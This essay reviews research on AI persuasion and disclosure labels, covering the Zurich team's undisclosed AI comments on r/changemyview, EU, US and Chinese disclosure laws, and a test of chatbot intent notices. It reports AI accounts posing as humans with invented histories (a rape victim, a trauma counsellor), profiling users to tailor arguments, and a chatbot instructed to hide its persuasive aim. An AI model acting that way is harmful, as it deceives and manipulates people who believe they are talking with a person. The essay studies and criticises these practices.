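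Chatbots seem able to persuade people even on sensitive subjects. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that talking with a chatbot reduced belief by 13.1 points relative to an unrelated conversation, which is within the range Costello and colleagues had found for conspiracy theories in general. But Rabb's team did not test the chatbot under a human label, which might have reduced belief even more.

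Tone is a less obvious possible explanation. Rewriting the chatbot's messages to sound human made them less polite, and people may tolerate bluntness more from a person than from a machine. Ballot and colleagues think this is unlikely, because Boissin and colleagues found that a human-like style made no difference under either label. But unpublished experiments that Rand described in his interview give the idea some support. In those experiments, a condescending tone made a chatbot less effective at debunking when people knew it was an AI, but not when they thought it was an expert.

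The samples also differed. Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who opposed the vaccine, had used chatbots before and had agreed in advance to join studies involving deception. Boissin and colleagues recruited from a broader online panel. Experience with chatbots could plausibly produce algorithm aversion.

Finally, people may have become more suspicious of AI between the two experiments. Ballot and colleagues suggest this, citing disappointing experiences with chatbots and critical news coverage. Growing suspicion would also help explain why Lu, Tormala and Duhachek's participants thought AI less biased than people, while Ballot's thought it less neutral. But the time between the two experiments was probably short. Costello was already describing a result like Boissin's to Nautilus in 2024, and the model Ballot and colleagues used came out in May 2025. Also, around the end of 2025,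 most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group still had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias.

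## Undisclosed bots, disclosure laws and a test of the European rule (2025 and 2026)

People in a paid study often suspect that the "person" typing to them is a program, but they may have less reason to suspect this on a public forum. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, as though people had written them. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its writer a "delta".

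### The Zurich experiment

The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the method. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. In one version, the models received only the post. In a second, they also received another model's guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the author's last 100 posts and comments. A third version used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

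The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because the team discarded posts that had since disappeared. The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, those based on the post alone 17%, and those modelled on past successes 9%. Human comments earned one 3% of the time, so the team reported that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

That comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because the human figure averages over everyone who replied, including people who wrote a quick sentence, while each AI comment was the best of 16. Against individual members who commented regularly, the personalised version still ranked in the 99th percentile. The team also lost 55% of its posts, and if authors who remained unconvinced were more likely to delete theirs, the AI's success rates are too high. A delta is also a public acknowledgement of a good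 argument, and nobody measured the authors' beliefs before and after.

The experiment can't measure whether an AI label would have changed how often the comments earned deltas, because none of them carried one.

Some accounts also invented personal histories. The moderators' announcement, *META* by the CMV Mod Team (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Someone who gave a delta to the supposed rape victim may have been persuaded by the argument, by the belief that a person was writing, or by the experience that person claimed. An AI label would have exposed the experience as false, which is a much bigger change than replacing a human author with an AI.

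According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. But members may have kept earlier suspicions to themselves, since the CMV Mod Team had to reassure them that a forum rule did not stop them discussing the fake accounts. Reddit had also already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service.

### Defence, objections and aftermath

The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI-written comments. They also pointed out that people come to this forum to hear arguments against their own views.

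The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. They also objected that the team had switched from the values-based arguments in its approved plan to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission. In its instructions to the profiling model, the team falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent, 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* (2025).

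Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, since people who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part.

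Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, was more reserved in an interview, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025). She accepts that researchers can sometimes proceed without consent if the risk is low, no other method would answer the question and the knowledge is worth it. They must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission. In her view, the fake trauma therapist probably made the study more than low-risk, though she admitted that she might not have foreseen it on an ethics committee.

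The university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and given the team non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but defended publication, saying the project yielded important insights at minimal risk. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish. They also stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". The university opened an internal investigation and promised stricter reviews. It later told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that responsibility lay with the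 researchers.

### Who has to disclose what

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50(1), providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Under Article 50(4), organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, or to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must say so.

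The duty to label text does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a visible label as long as an editor has checked it. Many of the messages in the experiments on written labels therefore fall outside the rule.

Article 50(1) makes an exception to its disclosure rule where the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that the Commission reads this exception narrowly and expects there to be "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant for professional developers may qualify, but a chatbot on a consumer helpdesk does not, and calling the chatbot an "assistant" isn't sufficient notice. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* reports that the Commission's examples of systems that must identify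 themselves include bots on social networks. However, the Act excludes some research systems, so it might not have applied to the Zurich accounts.

Only the duty to add machine-readable marking started late, and only for systems already on the market before August. They had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, which puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Platforms that only carry other people's AI content have no labelling duty under the Act, though the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) encourage them to keep the marking in place.

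American law is narrower and varies by state. California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001, took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but an operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law would not cover most arguments on r/changemyview, since they concern neither a sale nor an election. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an early draft because it feared platforms would mislabel real people as bots or remove them.

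Newer state laws deal with chatbots more directly:

- California's Senate Bill 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could take it for a human. Users known to be minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours.
- New York has required a notice at the start of conversations with AI companions, and every three hours in long ones, since November 2025.
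- Maine requires businesses to give notice where a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it human.
- Utah generally requires businesses to disclose only when a customer clearly asks, with stricter rules for licensed professions in high-risk conversations.

Congress considered broader rules in 2023. Representative Ritchie Torres proposed a disclaimer on everything that generative AI produces. Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy proposed visible labels for AI-made content and chatbots, and Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Yvette Clarke proposed disclaimers on political adverts with AI-made images or video. None of these bills passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

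China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require more of platforms than Europe's do. Companies that generate content must add visible labels where the public could be confused, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Users who post AI-made content must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn readers when they find one or suspect that the content is AI-made.

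### A test of the European notice

In the last week of July 2026, days before Article 50 took effect, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested the kind of notice it requires. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with instructions to persuade through facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Participants were told that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

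One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the Commission's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat, then a banner throughout it. The third group's card and banner also disclosed the chatbot's intent. The card said that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion, named the position it would argue for and quoted part of those instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot was the same for everyone and had no information about which notice people had seen.

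| Notice | Average shift towards the policy (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points |

After adjusting for people's starting positions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the effect of the AI disclosure label at 0.06 points. Their equivalence test, with a limit of 3.7 points set in advance, checks separately whether the data rule out a loss or a gain of that size or larger. Both checks must succeed at the 5% level, which happens exactly when the 90% interval lies between −3.7 and 3.7. The interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08, so the data ruled out both by a wide margin.

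The 3.7-point limit was generous, since it would have allowed the label to remove 29% of the persuasion. The interval is more informative, because it makes a loss of more than about 2 points, or 16%, unlikely. The study is still the best evidence that an AI notice on a chatbot has little effect on the chatbot's influence.

When asked afterwards, 98% of those who had seen no notice said they had talked to an AI chatbot, as did 99% of those who had seen the AI label. Nearly 30% of the group without a notice remembered seeing an AI label. Almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI without being told by the notice, so the result is not evidence that people are indifferent to whether they are talking to a human.

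The same probably goes for Ibrahim and colleagues' study of flattering chatbots. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any rating of the chatbot. Its estimated effect on people's sense of being in the right was −0.05 standard deviations (interval −0.15 to 0.06), and its effect on their willingness to make amends was just as small. A further warning that such flattery had been shown to harm relationships and well-being did not reliably change either outcome. The result bears directly on the state laws for companion chatbots, which rely heavily on this basic notice.

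### Disclosing the aim

The intent disclosure gave people new information, and it reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), with an estimated reduction for all 60 policies. People who saw it were more aware that someone was trying to persuade them and argued back more, both in their heads and in the chat. About 15% wrote an explicit disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with 7% of those who saw no notice. The disclosure didn't make people leave early and hardly made them angrier, but they thought worse of the campaign and were more in favour of holding it publicly accountable.

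The cause of this reduction is less clear. The card disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its order to hide the aim all at once, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effects. Learning that a chatbot has orders to conceal something is a good reason to distrust it. A campaign with an openly persuasive chatbot would have no such order to disclose, and might lose much less of its persuasive effect. Some participants may also have reported less change because the card had just told them that someone wanted to change their minds.

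The test used one model, one style of persuasion and policies on which AI had already proved persuasive. Participants had to complete two rounds of conversation, whereas in real life people could close the window after reading the card, which would reduce the campaign's influence further. They could also see so many cards that they stop reading them.

### How much a notice could matter elsewhere

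A simple estimate, which comes from none of these studies, helps to connect the chatbot results with the Reddit case:

loss of persuasion from a notice ≈ share of people who would otherwise think the source human × label effect

Ballot and colleagues found a 5.9-point human advantage. Based on that figure, a notice would lower the AI's persuasiveness by about 0.1 points if 2% of people were mistaken about the source, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. The reduction would be about 1.5 points if a quarter were mistaken, and the full 5.9 if everyone were.

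The estimate assumes that everyone sees and believes the notice, and that it has no effect on people who already knew. It also assumes that correcting a mistake has the same effect as labelling the source from the start. People who discover halfway through an argument that their opponent is a program may feel tricked and react more strongly. The 5.9-point figure is also uncertain. If the true label effect is zero, which is consistent with Boissin and colleagues' result, a notice would not change how persuasive the AI is, however many people are mistaken.

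Article 50 exempts obvious cases and so, in line with the formula, requires a notice only where people could mistake an AI for a person. But operators who want their bots to pass for people have the most to lose by complying.

r/changemyview bans undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators say they would have turned the study down. An honest label lets moderators enforce their forum's rules, whether or not it changes readers' opinions of the argument.

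### Consent, honesty and their costs

The Commission gives several reasons for disclosure. Some are about consequences, such as reducing large-scale manipulation, and the evidence on AI labels is discouraging for these. Others are about autonomy and dignity. In the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said that the guidelines help citizens "know when they are interacting with AI", an aim that doesn't depend on anyone being less persuaded.

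The Reddit case shows why people might care about disclosure anyway. Someone who answers a stranger's account of being abused gives time and sympathy, and perhaps a painful story of their own, because they think they are talking to a person. The moderators called their forum "a decidedly human space", and its members had no chance to decide whether to argue with a machine. A notice would have let them choose, even if the arguments had stayed just as convincing.

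One objection to labels is that they can make true text seem less accurate. An intent disclosure would presumably weaken a health authority's truthful chatbot as well as a misleading campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise this problem themselves, since governments may want to use chatbots to inform people. But some of the lost persuasion may be harmless, because people who argue back against a chatbot instructed to persuade with information are often right to. In the earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, that instruction lowered the share of GPT-4o's claims that fact-checking rated accurate from 78% to 62%.

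The other objection is that disclosure gives an advantage to campaigns that hide their bots. An honest campaign loses little by using a plain AI label where people already recognise the chatbot, but an intent disclosure could halve its influence and damage its reputation, while a competitor that says nothing keeps both. Readers who get used to labels may also start to assume that anything unlabelled is human, which would make hidden bots more convincing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because a campaign can otherwise misstate its purpose. But an audit requires a known operator, and Reddit's moderators learned who was behind the accounts only because the researchers wrote to them.
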